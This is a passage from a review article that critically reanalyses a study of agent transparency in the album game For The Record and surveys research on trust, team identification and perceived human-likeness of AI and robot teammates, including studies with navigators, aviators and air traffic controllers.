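The first three make up what Leach and colleagues call self-investment, and the other two self-definition. Tulli and colleagues used solidarity, satisfaction and homogeneity, again rated from 1 to 7. Leaving out centrality makes sense, since a band that existed for 15 minutes is unlikely to become central to a player's self-image. Homogeneity is an awkward choice for this game because two agents with the same strategy may seem very similar to each other, which could raise the score even if the player feels like an outsider.

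The Godspeed questionnaire, which Bartneck and colleagues developed for research on robots, covers five impressions: anthropomorphism (resemblance to a human), animacy (seeming alive), likeability, perceived intelligence and perceived safety. People rate the robot on five-point scales between opposite words, such as "unfriendly" and "friendly" or "foolish" and "sensible". Tulli and colleagues used only the likeability and perceived intelligence parts.

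The researchers measured perceived human-likeness with two separate questions, about how human-like and how natural the agents' strategies seemed. The answers therefore concern how the agents played more than how they looked or spoke, and are not directly comparable with Godspeed anthropomorphism scores from other experiments.

The ratings within each scale agreed closely, with internal consistency between 0.91 and 0.98 out of 1. This shows that the questions in each scale measured something in common, but not that they measured what the scale was meant to measure.

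### Opposite effects that cancelled out

The table gives the p-values for each measure. The interaction column shows whether the effect of transparency depended on the agents' strategy.

| Measure | Transparency | Strategy | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's cooperation | 0.573 | 0.072 | 0.997 |
| Trust | 0.563 | below 0.001 | 0.026 |
| Team identification | 0.106 | 0.078 | 0.017 |
| Perceived human-likeness | 0.704 | 0.098 | 0.033 |
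| Likeability | 0.973 | 0.026 | 0.429 |
| Perceived intelligence | 0.422 | 0.002 | 0.179 |

Disclosing the strategy did not detectably change how people played. Out of four choices, they defected an average of 1.11 times with cooperative agents, 1.06 times with tit-for-tat agents and 1.70 times with individualistic agents. Tulli and colleagues suggest that people partly reciprocated, since the individualistic agents cooperated least, but the overall difference between strategies was not quite significant.

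The researchers had expected transparency to increase cooperation because, in economic experiments, people tend to contribute more when they can see what others have chosen. In For The Record, players could see this in both conditions, since even the non-transparent agents announced their moves. The experiment therefore tested only whether also knowing the agents' plan increased cooperation. Players had the most reason to respond to the plan when the agents played tit-for-tat, because the player's own choice then decided whether both agents would cooperate. Yet nothing suggests that players responded more to the announcement of this plan than to the others.

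The study could easily have missed a modest effect. With 28 people in the non-transparent games and 52 in the transparent ones, a conventional test would detect a difference of half a standard deviation, or a little under half a choice, only slightly more than half the time. Correia, Gomes and colleagues (2020) used the same game in *The Dark Side of Embodiment* and also found no difference in cooperation. They warn that four choices may be too few to reveal one.

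For trust and team identification, the averages for each kind of agent show why transparency had no significant effect overall.

| Agents' strategy | Trust: move only | Trust: plan disclosed | Identification: move only | Identification: plan disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 5.98 | 4.90 | 5.19 | 4.15 |
| Individualistic | 3.81 | 4.89 | 3.32 | 5.06 |
| Tit for tat | 4.95 | 5.51 | 3.98 | 5.27 |

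When the agents disclosed their plans, trust was 1.08 points higher with individualistic agents and 1.08 points lower with cooperative ones, so the two differences cancel out in a simple average. Identification was 1.74 points higher with individualistic agents and 1.29 points higher with tit-for-tat agents, but 1.04 points lower with cooperative agents.

Of these six differences, only the higher identification with transparent individualistic agents was significant in the researchers' own comparisons (p = 0.002). The difference is large, about 1.3 standard deviations, but its true size is uncertain because the sample was only 30 people, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 2.8 points. It would remain significant even after a strict correction for comparing three strategies on three measures.

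Tulli and colleagues report no significant differences in trust. A simple two-group test on the published averages gives p-values of about 0.02 for individualistic agents, 0.055 for cooperative agents and 0.2 for tit-for-tat agents. The researchers may have corrected for multiple comparisons, which would explain why they did not report the difference for individualistic agents as significant. The evidence that disclosure raised trust in individualistic agents is therefore weak but not negligible.

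The paper gives no averages for human-likeness. According to its discussion, scores tended to be lower when cooperative agents were transparent and higher when individualistic agents were, but neither difference was significant. For tit-for-tat agents, the discussion describes no effect of transparency, while an earlier passage describes a positive one.

Transparency may have helped the individualistic agents because knowing their plan made their behaviour look better. In the winning games of the 2019 robot experiment, the first and third albums failed and the others succeeded. If Tulli and colleagues used the same order, which they do not state, their individualistic agents would have alternated between instrument and marketing. Without an explanation, this could look erratic or greedy. A player who knew the rule could see that the agents would help whenever the band had just failed, which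 is when it most needed help.

Disclosing the agents' plans may not have made trust better calibrated. When the agents disclosed only their moves, trust in cooperative agents was more than two points higher than trust in individualistic ones, in line with how much each contributed to the albums. When the agents disclosed their plans, the two averages were almost identical, at 4.90 and 4.89. If trust in a teammate should reflect how much it does for the team, players' trust was better calibrated without the plans. But higher trust in an individualistic agent with a known rule is reasonable if trust should reflect how well people can predict a teammate's actions. The experiment did not test whether players could predict the agents' choices, so it cannot show whether disclosing the plans made calibration better or worse.

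### Forty missing players and thirteen extra ones

These averages cover only the 80 players who remained after Tulli and colleagues excluded those who did not finish, reported the wrong final score or gave wrong answers about the rules. Excluding many players may be hard to avoid when people play this game online. In *The Dark Side of Embodiment*, only 41 of the 89 players recruited through Mechanical Turk passed the checks.

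The losses were uneven. The next table shows how many players remained in each group, out of 20.

| Agents' strategy | Move only | Plan disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 6 | 13 |
| Individualistic | 13 | 17 |
| Tit for tat | 9 | 9 |

The paper's text gives 11 players instead of 9 for the tit-for-tat agents that disclosed only their moves. The standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people. For trust in this group, the standard deviation is 0.711 and the standard error is 0.239, so the square root is about 3, which implies 9 players. That also fits the paper's total of 18 for both tit-for-tat groups.

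The six groups add up to 67 players, but the paper reports 80. Its count of 28 players in the non-transparent games matches the group sizes, but its count of 52 in the transparent games is 13 more than those three groups contain.

The other 13 players may have played with agents using a fourth strategy that only transparent agents used, which would account for the figures in the statistical tests. In this kind of analysis, the last number in brackets after F is the number of players minus the number of groups. Tulli and colleagues report 73 for 80 players, so they apparently analysed seven groups instead of six. For the effect of strategy, the first number in brackets is one less than the number of strategies. They report 3, which implies four strategies.

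The paper does not describe such a strategy. One possibility is an agent that always defects, which other experiments with For The Record have used. But six groups of 20 already account for all 120 recruits, so if there was a seventh group, the number of recruits is also wrong.

If the analysis included an extra group, the significant effects of strategy on trust, likeability and intelligence would partly reflect agents that readers know nothing about. The interactions between strategy and transparency would be affected less, because the effect of transparency can't be measured in a strategy with only transparent agents. The group's players would influence the interaction tests only through the estimate of how much people's ratings vary.

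The paper's results for perceived intelligence contain two more errors. The averages are 5.39 for cooperative agents, 5.23 for individualistic agents and 6.11 for tit-for-tat agents, but the paper describes a five-point scale. Participants may have used a seven-point scale. For the interaction between transparency and strategy, the paper reports F(2,73) = 3.632 with p = 0.179, but an F of that size gives a p of about 0.03. If the F is right, transparency interacted with strategy on four measures rather than three. If the p is right, F should be about 1.8. The F and p values for trust, identification and human-likeness are consistent.

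### Could the exclusions have created the result?

Tulli and colleagues removed players who failed the checks after the game, but the agents' sentences could already have influenced who passed. The transparent agents mentioned the two skills in connection with a strategy, which may have helped some players understand the rules. With cooperative agents, 13 of 20 players remained when the agents disclosed their plan and only six when they did not. If only the most attentive players passed without that help, the two groups differed in attentiveness as well as in what the agents disclosed.

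A related thesis, *Effects of Agents Transparency on Teamwork*, gives further reason for concern. It reports two studies of the same game on Mechanical Turk, the first on the agents' strategies and the second on their transparency. Both compared, among other things, how people played and how they rated the agents and the team. The full sample produced few significant results. The promising interaction between strategy and transparency appeared in a smaller sample that excluded people based on how well they understood the game.

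One possible explanation for the thesis findings is that the effect is real, but including people who did not understand what a marketing point was for would hide it, because they could not make sense of the agents' plans. The filter could also have produced the interaction by leaving different kinds of people in different groups. Testing people on the rules before they encountered the agents would have distinguished these possibilities, because the agents' sentences could not then have affected who remained.

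According to the paper, the researchers collected the transparent and non-transparent data separately so that nobody took part twice, which also fits the two-study arrangement. They assigned the strategy at random, but apparently not the transparency. The non-transparent games may have come from the first study in the thesis, although neither source confirms this.

Separate collection matters because the people available on Mechanical Turk differ from week to week. If the later recruits rated more generously, the transparent agents would have scored higher regardless of what they disclosed. That would undermine the paper's clearest result, the 1.74-point difference in identification with individualistic agents, because it compares people from the two periods. The interactions between transparency and strategy are less vulnerable to this problem. More generous raters would shift the scores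 of all three strategies in the same direction, but transparent cooperative agents scored lower than their non-transparent counterparts, while the other transparent agents scored higher.

Tulli and colleagues tested six measures, and none of the three interactions would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple tests, which would require p to be below about 0.008. The three results also don't independently confirm one another, because someone who trusts a team usually identifies with it too. In the 2019 robot experiment, ratings of trust and identification each strongly predicted the other.

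The band always won, so the results also provide little evidence about teams that fail. In the robot experiment, winning raised identification from 3.47 to 4.27 but had no detectable effect on trust. It also made people more forgiving. Each band included one robot that always cooperated and one that always defected, and participants chose which one they would prefer as a future partner. After a defeat, 34 of 35 chose the cooperator, compared with 21 of 35 after a win.

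Tulli and colleagues' players may have been similarly lenient towards agents that openly planned to pursue their own profit after each success. If the band had been losing, players might have blamed the agents that announced this plan. So the benefit of disclosure for individualistic agents is the result most likely to change if the dice were fair.

### Why might openness hurt an agent that always helps?

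The data do not establish that adding transparency to an unconditional cooperator "negatively affects the measured dimensions", as the paper's abstract claims. Trust and identification were both about a point lower with transparency, but with 13 players in one group and six in the other, a conventional test would miss a difference of one standard deviation about half the time. The 95% confidence interval for identification runs from a fall of 2.7 points to a rise of 0.6. Tulli and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that the differences were not significant and call for further research.

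The significant interactions do not fill this gap, because they could arise if transparency helped individualistic agents and made no difference to cooperative ones.

Still, the fall on all three measures needs an explanation if it is real. Tulli and colleagues guess that it has to do with human-likeness. An agent that announces that it will always improve its instrument reveals a strategy that is bad for its own profit and that a human player would probably not follow. The players' behaviour gives this some support, since on average they defected in about a quarter of their choices even when both agents always cooperated. The intelligence ratings fit this explanation less well, because although cooperative agents scored lower than tit-for-tat agents, the individualistic agents, which pursued their own profit, scored lowest.

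Tulli and colleagues point out that the guess does not cover trust or identification. A strategy that reduces the agent's own profit helps the band, so players had good reason to welcome it. The researchers call this result counter-intuitive and do not explain it.

The announcement may have changed how players interpreted the agent's help. A player who sees a partner improve its instrument after every album can think it is responding to the band's needs or to the player's own cooperation. Once the agent announces that it always does this, the player knows it would have done the same for anyone, including a free-rider. By contrast, the tit-for-tat agents' average scores for trust and identification were higher when they announced that their help depended on the player. This explanation fits the averages, but nobody asked the players how they interpreted the agents' help.

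Players who had just put a point into marketing might also have taken it as a reproach to read that both partners always put the band first, but another experiment with For The Record makes this less likely. In *Walk the Talk!* (2019), Correia, Chandra and colleagues analysed data from 46 people who each played with one robot that always cooperated and another that always defected. For some of them, the cooperative robot criticised the player for defecting, with remarks such as "You could help more our team..." The researchers concluded that a robot can criticise people without damaging their view of it, as long as it follows its own advice. A mild statement of policy would probably do no damage either, although players may react differently to robots in the room than to text on a screen.

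People do not seem to dislike unconditional cooperators in general. Of the 41 online players in *The Dark Side of Embodiment*, 40 preferred the agent that always cooperated to the one that always defected. They rated the cooperator's competence at 6.28 out of 7 and the defector's at 3.38. Those agents communicated only through text and, like Tulli and colleagues' non-transparent agents, announced their moves but not their plans. However, each cooperator played alongside a defector, which would make almost any partner look good. In Tulli and colleagues' games, both agents cooperated, so players had no such contrast.

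Players of cooperative agents may simply have found the plan tedious or mechanical, because it added almost nothing to what they could see from the moves and two agents repeated it before album after album. Or the six players in the non-transparent group may have been unusually enthusiastic, since their average trust of 5.98 was the highest of any group.

A follow-up experiment could separate some of these explanations by having the agents give a reason for their plan. An agent might announce that it always improves its instrument because a band with three failed albums loses everything. If people had trusted the cooperative agents less because they seemed foolish, the reason should restore that trust by making the strategy look sensible. But it would lower trust further if people had disliked the repetition, because each announcement would be longer.

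## What else makes people identify with agents as teammates or see them as human-like?

In the album game, team identification was more than a point higher or lower when the agents disclosed their plans, depending on their strategy. But the groups had only six to 17 players, and the agents varied only in their strategy and what they disclosed. Other experiments have tested different influences on the same feelings, which helps show how large the effect of disclosure is by comparison.

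### Believing that a teammate is an AI

Georganta and Ulfert (2024), in *Would you trust an AI team member?*, compared all-human teams with teams that supposedly included an AI. They analysed 247 two-member teams and 106 three-member teams, recruited at universities in Germany and the Netherlands. The members designed a fitness app together by text chat, and each had facts that the others needed. In about half of the teams, the software developer was presented as an AI but was actually another participant, because the researchers considered the AI of the time incapable of natural conversation. Developers in both kinds of team had practised the same writing style, which included sticking to the facts and avoiding emotion.

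The researchers distinguished two kinds of trust in a teammate. Cognitive trust is based on how reliable and competent the teammate seems, and affective trust on emotional closeness. The table shows how the other members rated the developer for both, from 1 to 5, and how much they identified with the team, based on a single question with a top score of 7.

| | Pairs: all human | Pairs: with an "AI" | Threes: all human | Threes: with an "AI" |
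|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust | 4.25 | 3.95 | 3.95 | 3.93 |
| Affective trust | 3.51 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.21 |
| Team identification | 5.23 | 4.66 | 5.28 | 5.30 |

In pairs, people with an "AI" partner had significantly less cognitive trust and identified significantly less with the team. Both differences were about a third of a standard deviation. Affective trust did not differ significantly. But the distinction between cognitive and affective trust may be less clear than these results suggest, because the paper's example of a cognitive trust statement is about freely sharing "ideas, feelings, and hopes", which sounds more like closeness.

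The finding on identification was exploratory, one of five comparisons the researchers added to their planned tests. Its p-value of about 0.011 is just above the 0.01 threshold for a strict correction for five tests. The paper's correlation table lists a non-significant correlation of −0.09 between having an "AI" partner and identification, but the published averages imply about −0.16, so the table entry is probably a mistake.

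In teams of three, none of these ratings differed significantly. The 95% confidence interval for identification runs from about 0.4 points lower with an "AI" to 0.5 points higher, so a drop as large as the one in pairs is unlikely. A second human may give people someone to identify with, but the experiments did not test this explanation. It is also uncertain whether the effect on identification differed between pairs and teams of three, since a simple test gives a p-value of about 0.06.

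The participants who played the AI also trusted their human partners less than the other developers did, on both kinds of trust, although they knew these partners were people. Pretending to be a machine may have changed how they wrote or how they saw the team, so their partners may have reacted to the conversation as well as to the word "AI".

Identification in the album game was 1.74 points higher when individualistic agents disclosed their plans, about three times the difference between all-human and human-AI pairs. The questionnaires differed and the album-game estimate is very uncertain, so this does not establish that disclosure matters more than whether a partner is human.

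### Autonomy, emotion and communication

Theorists have suggested that people will see an agent as more of a teammate if it can act more independently. *Is it me or is it us* (Müller, Graf and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a pre-registered experiment, meaning the researchers recorded their plans in advance. Each of the 94 participants experienced agents with no, partial and high autonomy. The researchers measured team identity, how much people felt the tasks depended on each other, whether each partner seemed to have a unique role, and whether the agent seemed to be a team member or a tool.

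All four ratings were higher with partial autonomy than with none, but did not change significantly between partial and high autonomy. Müller and colleagues describe the relationship as an inverted U, with the strongest sense of being a team at partial autonomy, but a plateau fits the results just as well. Participants' comments suggested that once an agent had some autonomy, collaboration and human-like cues mattered more than additional autonomy. The researchers conclude that communication is more important than autonomy for seeing an agent as a team member. They base this conclusion on what participants said about their experience, since the experiment varied autonomy.

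The emotions an agent expresses can also affect how people feel about their team. In an experiment by Correia, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2018), people teamed up with robots in a competitive game. One robot expressed emotions on behalf of its team and the other expressed individual emotions. People with the first kind of robot reported that they identified with their team more and trusted it more, and they found the robot more likeable. People can learn something from an emotional remark about how the robot relates to them, even if the remark doesn't reveal a plan or a reason. Communication can therefore strengthen identification without disclosure in the sense of the SAT model.

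Winning also raised identification in the 2019 album game with robots. Correia and colleagues found that people rated the cooperative robot's social qualities more favourably than the selfish robot's whether the band won or lost, but rated the two robots' competence differently only after a defeat. Studies using robot versions of the game varied whether the robots cooperated, had bodies or criticised the player, but not whether they disclosed a plan in advance. These studies therefore cannot confirm or contradict Tulli and colleagues' results.

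Two experiments described earlier did vary an agent's disclosures and measure people's bond with it. The decision trees in Minecraft strengthened that bond, while the spoken messages in Overcooked weakened it. Together with the album game, these results suggest that the effect of disclosure on the relationship depends on what the agent discloses and how. The studies are too few and too different to estimate the usual effect reliably.

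### Voice, competence and the way people talk

Designers often try to make an agent seem human by giving it a human voice. Westby, Radke and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How voice and helpfulness shape perceptions in human–agent teams*, varying the agent's helpfulness as well as its voice. They divided 69 people into 20 teams and gave each team 40 minutes to solve a puzzle about cursed treasure chests. An audio-only "Puzzle Master", introduced as an AI assistant, gave every team six clues at fixed times. Its voice was either a recorded actor's or a computer's, and its clues were either true or false.

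The table shows how much higher people's total ratings were in each group than in the group with a robotic voice and false clues. The totals combine five ratings for human-likeness, five for animacy (how alive the agent seemed) and six for trust, each from 1 to 5.

| Voice and clues | Human-likeness | Animacy | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotic voice, false clues | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Robotic voice, true clues | +3.5 | +4.0 | +15.6 |
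| Human voice, false clues | +2.5 | +3.5 | +1.9 |
| Human voice, true clues | +1.2 | +0.9 | +14.3 |

True clues made the robotic-voiced agent seem more human and more alive. With the human voice, the pattern reversed, and the agent seemed less human when its clues were true. The interaction between voice and clues was significant for both ratings. Westby and colleagues suggest that people expected a human-sounding partner to struggle with the difficult puzzle as they did, and a robotic one to know more, but the researchers did not ask participants about these expectations. With the human voice, human-likeness ratings also differed by only about 1.3 points between true and false clues, and they report no separate test of this difference.

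The results for trust are clearer. True clues raised trust by about 16 points with the robotic voice and 12 with the human voice, while the human voice had no significant effect. Some of the large effect of true clues comes from the questionnaire, which asked whether the clues were helpful and whether the agent was useful in solving the puzzle. With only five teams per group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of voice. When the clues were false, the estimated effect of a human voice ranges from about 3 points lower trust to 7 points higher, well below the effect of true clues.

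The Puzzle Master could not respond to anyone, which limited it as a teammate. *The Dynamics of Trust and Verbal Anthropomorphism in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Cohen, Demir and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which a "synthetic pilot" had a more active role. In each of 22 teams, a navigator and a photographer worked with the pilot to photograph targets from a simulated drone, communicating by text over ten 40-minute missions. A trained experimenter secretly played the pilot, using a restricted vocabulary. From the second mission onwards, the pilot sometimes gave wrong information or took wrong actions.

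Cohen and colleagues counted messages that treated the pilot like a person, such as by calling it "he", asking what it felt or saying "please". They also counted messages that treated it as an object, such as by calling it "it" or "synthetic agent". Personifying remarks were less common in missions 8 and 9 than in mission 2, while objectifying remarks increased between some missions. The photographers' trust in the pilot also fell between the two sessions. Cohen and colleagues propose that researchers could use such language to track changes in trust as they happen, without interrupting the task for a questionnaire.

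The evidence for this is weak. The overall test found no significant change across missions (p = 0.13), and the researchers compared individual missions without correcting for the number of comparisons. Ten missions make 45 pairs, so a couple of significant differences would be expected by chance. A later analysis of this task also found that personifying remarks did not correlate with trust or with how human-like people rated the pilot, whereas objectifying remarks correlated with lower ratings of both. People may say "please" to a machine because it makes the conversation easier, without believing that it has a mind.

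### Why a human-like agent can win unearned trust

Making an agent look more human can raise the trust people report without changing how they act. Kulms and Kopp (2019), in *More Human-Likeness, More Trust?*, had people play a cooperative puzzle game with an agent that was presented as a computer, a virtual character or a human, and that gave advice of varying quality. People reported more trust in the more human-like agents, but only the quality of the advice affected whether they followed it. An experiment that measured trust only by questionnaire would have overestimated the effect of appearance on behavior.

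If human-likeness does affect reliance, signal detection theory suggests why it may not improve people's judgement. A face or voice is the same whether the agent is right or wrong, so it can make all of the agent's advice seem sounder but cannot help people tell which advice to reject. Human-likeness would therefore change response bias (c) but not sensitivity (d′).

Take an invented operator who accepts 80% of an agent's right recommendations and 40% of its wrong ones. Suppose a friendly face makes every recommendation seem sounder by 0.3 standard deviations. The operator now accepts about 87% of the right recommendations and 52% of the wrong ones. d′ remains 1.095, but c falls from −0.29 to −0.59. The effect on total accuracy depends on how reliable the agent is:

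| Agent's reliability | Correct decisions out of 100 before | Correct decisions out of 100 after |
|---|---|---|
| Right 75% of the time | 75 | 77.5 |
| Right 50% of the time | 70 | 67.7 |

The same face slightly helps people who work with the more reliable agent and harms those who work with the less reliable one. Both groups catch fewer of the agent's errors. By contrast, a display showing that the agent has overlooked rain on the route can improve d′, because it gives the operator information about a particular recommendation.

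Human-likeness may also affect how trust changes after an error. According to Cohen and colleagues, de Visser and colleagues found that people initially trusted less human-like agents more, but lost less trust in visibly human-like agents after a failure. This difference in lost trust disappeared when the agents apologised in a human-like way. Losing less trust is useful if people would otherwise abandon a good agent after one mistake, but if the agent has become unreliable, it delays people in lowering their trust when they should.

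An agent that looks almost human may also lose trust for reasons unrelated to its reliability. In 1970, the roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like robots more as they become more human-like, until the resemblance is close but imperfect. The robots then seem eerie, and people like them much less, a drop known as the uncanny valley. People's liking recovers for robots that are nearly indistinguishable from humans.

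*Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani, 2025) reviewed 53 studies of the uncanny valley and trust or related outcomes, such as perceived competence. Of the 41 that tested a link, 17 reported a direct effect, 24 reported an indirect effect or one that depended on other factors, and 10 reported no effect. Ten studies fell into both of the first two groups. In one of the strongest studies, by Mathur and Reichling, people saw robots' faces and decided how much virtual money to entrust to each robot. They entrusted less to robots whose faces fell into the uncanny valley, although they knew nothing about how the robots would behave.

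The drop in trust varied with people's age and the robot's role. The review describes an online study by Tu and colleagues of 255 people, in which young and middle-aged adults found almost human robots less trustworthy. But among people aged 60 or over, trust kept rising with human-likeness. In another study, by Jung and colleagues, an almost human appearance reduced trust less when the robot was presented as a tutor than as a hotel receptionist.

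Most of this evidence concerns first impressions. In 42 of the 53 studies, participants had only indirect contact with an agent, such as looking at images or recordings or reading transcripts. Only seven studies measured behaviour, and none measured trust through people's behaviour during a real interaction with an agent. Alipour and colleagues also accepted each study's own interpretation when counting effects. The review gives designers reason to test whether an agent looks eerie, but provides little evidence on whether eeriness would still affect trust after people had seen the agent succeed or fail many times.

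### Can disclosure make an agent seem human?

An agent that states its intentions may lead people to see a mind behind its actions. Tulli and colleagues suspected the opposite effect for their cooperative agents, which may have seemed less human because they announced a rule of always helping. Both ideas are plausible, since people have intentions but rarely follow one rule in every situation.

*Explain yourself! Effects of Explanations in Human-Robot Interaction* (Ambsdorf, Munir and colleagues, 2022) provides the most direct evidence for the first idea. In early 2021, 92 people watched online videos of two simulated humanoid robots playing a complicated form of tic-tac-toe against each other. For 61 participants, one robot explained its moves, for example by saying that it had blocked its opponent from winning part of the board, and the other only announced them. For the other 31, both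 robots only announced their moves. Participants bet on the winner after each video and rated both robots at the end.

The 61 participants gave the explaining robots an average human-likeness score of 12.4 and their opponents 11.0 (p = 0.043), a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. This result is fragile, because the researchers combined the scores for the red and blue robots only after finding no significant difference between individual robots.

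The result for animacy is stronger. The blue robot scored 15.7 when it explained its moves and 12.4 in the group where neither robot explained anything (p = 0.027). But the same comparison was not significant for the red robot (p = 0.19). Explaining did not make either robot seem significantly more competent or intelligent.

The explanations had little to do with how the robots chose their moves. A neural network made each choice, and a separate program then used 12 hand-written rules to find a justification that people would understand. The robots therefore seemed more human because of explanations that had not been shown to reflect their decision process. The explaining robot also said more, so testing whether the reasons themselves mattered would require a placebo explanation of similar length.

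A robot that thinks aloud may have a similar effect. Pipitone, Geraci and colleagues (2021), in *Robot's Inner Speech Effects on Trust and Anthropomorphic Cues in Human-Robot Cooperation*, measured people's views before and after they worked with a robot that talked to itself during the task. Trust and perceived human-likeness both rose. But getting to know the robot could also explain the rise, so a comparison with a robot that did the same work silently would be more informative.

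The wording of a disclosure may matter as well as its content. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, a 2024 study of how people describe technical systems, participants compared human-like descriptions of systems with more neutral ones. When the human-like description presented the system as something that thinks or knows, participants said they would personally trust that system more in 56.5% of choices (p < 0.001). When it presented the system as acting on its own, the figure was 47.3%, which did not differ significantly from half. The first effect is small, and the study tested descriptions of systems, not statements by agents. Still, an explanation that begins "I thought" might seem more human than an impersonal one that gives the same reason.

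The idea that a rigid rule makes an agent seem mechanical has less support. In the album game, human-likeness ratings tended to be lower when cooperative agents disclosed their rule, but the difference was not significant. In the puzzle experiment, the human-voiced agent seemed less human when all its clues were right, perhaps because its behaviour seemed too perfect for a person. This parallel is indirect, because the agent never stated a rule.

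Both ideas could be right. The tic-tac-toe robots explained each move in terms of the current board, as a human player might, while the cooperative agents in the album game repeated a rule that did not depend on what anyone else did. This would explain why disclosure seemed to have opposite effects, but the experiments also differed in almost every other way. For example, participants watched talking robots in one and played with agents that used speech bubbles in the other. None of these experiments changed how rigid a plan sounded while keeping the agent's behaviour the same.

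Disclosing a plan might also make an agent seem more human by first making it feel like part of the team. Eyssel and Kuchenbrandt found in 2012 that people attributed more human qualities to a robot when it supposedly belonged to their own national group. In the album game, average identification and human-likeness tended to rise and fall together. The researchers measured both only after the game, so the data cannot show which changed first, or whether people gave higher scores on everything to agents they liked.

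Appearance can also influence what people want an agent to disclose. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025), people expected more explanations in human terms, such as what a robot thought, perceived or wanted, from robots that looked more human. The correlation was only 0.18 (p = 0.018), and none of these three kinds of explanation correlated significantly on its own. People may therefore expect a human-like robot to explain itself in these terms even when an account of its sensors and calculations would be more accurate.

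## Do the findings hold for professionals and in workplaces?

Most participants in the experiments so far were students or online workers who had just learned the task and risked a small bonus at most. Professionals can compare an agent's reasoning with their own, and may need fewer reasons from it. Their mistakes at work can also lose money or kill people, but researchers can rarely reproduce those stakes. In recent studies of navigators, pilots and air traffic controllers, no real ship or aircraft was at risk.

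### Navigators and a collision-avoidance system

Ships that steer themselves would still need human supervisors. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) asked 34 nautical navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings (*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*). The navigators saw 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex. The researchers used four levels of transparency, which differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

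The researchers fitted the displays closely to the job. According to *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, they first observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what information people need to avoid collisions, then developed the interface in workshops with five navigators.

More transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without increasing their mental workload. Complex traffic generally reduced awareness, but transparency offset the loss in comprehension, so navigators could still follow the system's reasoning. They took longer to understand its decisions and plans when the display included its reasoning. Stowers and colleagues had also found slower responses, whereas students were faster with the Recommender's fuller display, perhaps because its graphs left them less to compare.

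As with the decision trees in Minecraft, people may have read some of the answers off the display. The experiment measured awareness, workload and performance, but not trust or reliance. The results support transparency as an aid to understanding, but don't show whether a navigator would overrule a dangerous manoeuvre. Van de Merwe and colleagues advise caution when time is short.

### Aviators and automation that takes over tasks

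Adaptive automation takes on more tasks when the operator is busy and returns them when the operator has too little to do. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested it on 24 US Army aviators who averaged about 2,590 flight hours. On a desktop simulator, the aviators did four tasks at once: turning off warning lights, retuning radios, keeping a moving circle on a target and balancing fuel between tanks.

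A program estimated the aviators' workload from the tasks under way. When the estimate passed a limit, the program either suggested taking over a particular job or took it over automatically. The transparent display showed the workload estimate and the limits that triggered a handover, and it had controls for changing how the program decided. The opaque display had only a switch for each job. Every aviator worked for ten minutes with each combination of display and handover method.

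Vogl and colleagues conclude that transparency increased workload and reduced situation awareness, and they recommend opaque displays as the default, but their data mostly contradict this. The table averages their results over the two handover methods.

| Measure | Opaque | Transparent | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated workload (0 to 100) | 61.4 | 61.0 | No |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.63 | 0.80 | Yes |
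| Warning-light score (0 to 100) | 65.2 | 67.5 | Yes |
| Awareness: perception (0 to 1) | 0.57 | 0.63 | No |
| Awareness: comprehension (0 to 1) | 0.78 | 0.70 | Yes |
| Awareness: projection (0 to 1) | 0.29 | 0.63 | Yes |
| Trust in the program's performance (1 to 7) | 4.0 | 4.1 | No |

Only comprehension was significantly better with the opaque display. The contradiction probably comes from a mix-up over plus and minus signs. The researchers made the performance scores negative so that higher numbers would always mean more workload, but then seem to have read higher numbers as better performance. For awareness, they calculated a combined score in which projection counted negatively, then took the opaque display's high total as evidence of good projection.

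The results therefore give no good reason to hide the program's workings from pilots. They are not clear evidence for transparency either, because the transparent panel also gave aviators some control over the program. One projection question was about the time until the next workload prompt, which has little to do with understanding the automation.

Vogl and colleagues found that transparency had no significant effect on aviators' trust (p = 0.098), but the handover method did (p = 0.002). They conclude that people trust automation more when they themselves decide whether to hand over a task. This conclusion depends mainly on where the aviators looked, since neither of their two trust ratings differed significantly between the handover methods. The aviators spent about 13% of their viewing time on the fuel task when they had handed it over themselves, and 26% when the program had taken it.

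The researchers interpret less looking as more trust. But someone who loses control of a task without warning may look at it to find out what is happening, and checking is sensible when the program performs at only about 80%. The program's reliability never varied, so the experiment cannot show whether either method helped people match their trust to that reliability.

### Controllers and two agents

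Air traffic controllers keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) reports preliminary findings on how controllers judge agents that do this job. The controllers watched two agents direct simulated traffic and commented aloud.

Hawk follows rules and plans only its next instruction to an aircraft. Falcon looks for the best set of plans for many aircraft at once. Both displays listed the agent's recent instructions and, for a selected aircraft, highlighted the other aircraft that limited where it could safely and efficiently go. Falcon's display also drew its planned routes.

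The controllers judged the agents as they might judge a colleague. They first checked whether an agent had picked out the right aircraft. The display showed them that Hawk was too cautious. Hawk had marked one aircraft as relevant because a faster one was catching up with it, but the speed difference was only 12 knots, which the controllers considered "basically nothing".

They then considered whether the instructions made sense. Hawk kept directing one aircraft when they thought a competent controller would have let it resume its own navigation. They could see what Hawk was doing but not why, and described it as "over controlling".

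Hawk was generally easier to interpret than Falcon. The controllers saw the benefit of Falcon's complete plans, but one described the display as "a lot to interpret". To understand one route, a controller might have to consider several others that Falcon had planned with it. Even experts can therefore find an accurate display of a complicated plan harder to use than a list of simple moves.

Transparency did not guarantee trust. The controllers often thought the agents fell short of good controlling, and became more negative when they saw the same failing again. An agent that kept aircraft safely apart could still lose the controllers' trust if it did so clumsily.

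The study shows which standards controllers apply, but not how much the displays helped, because nobody watched the agents without the displays. Procter and colleagues do not report how many controllers took part. The controllers managed no traffic of their own and did not have to accept or reject the agents' instructions.

### When experts follow wrong advice

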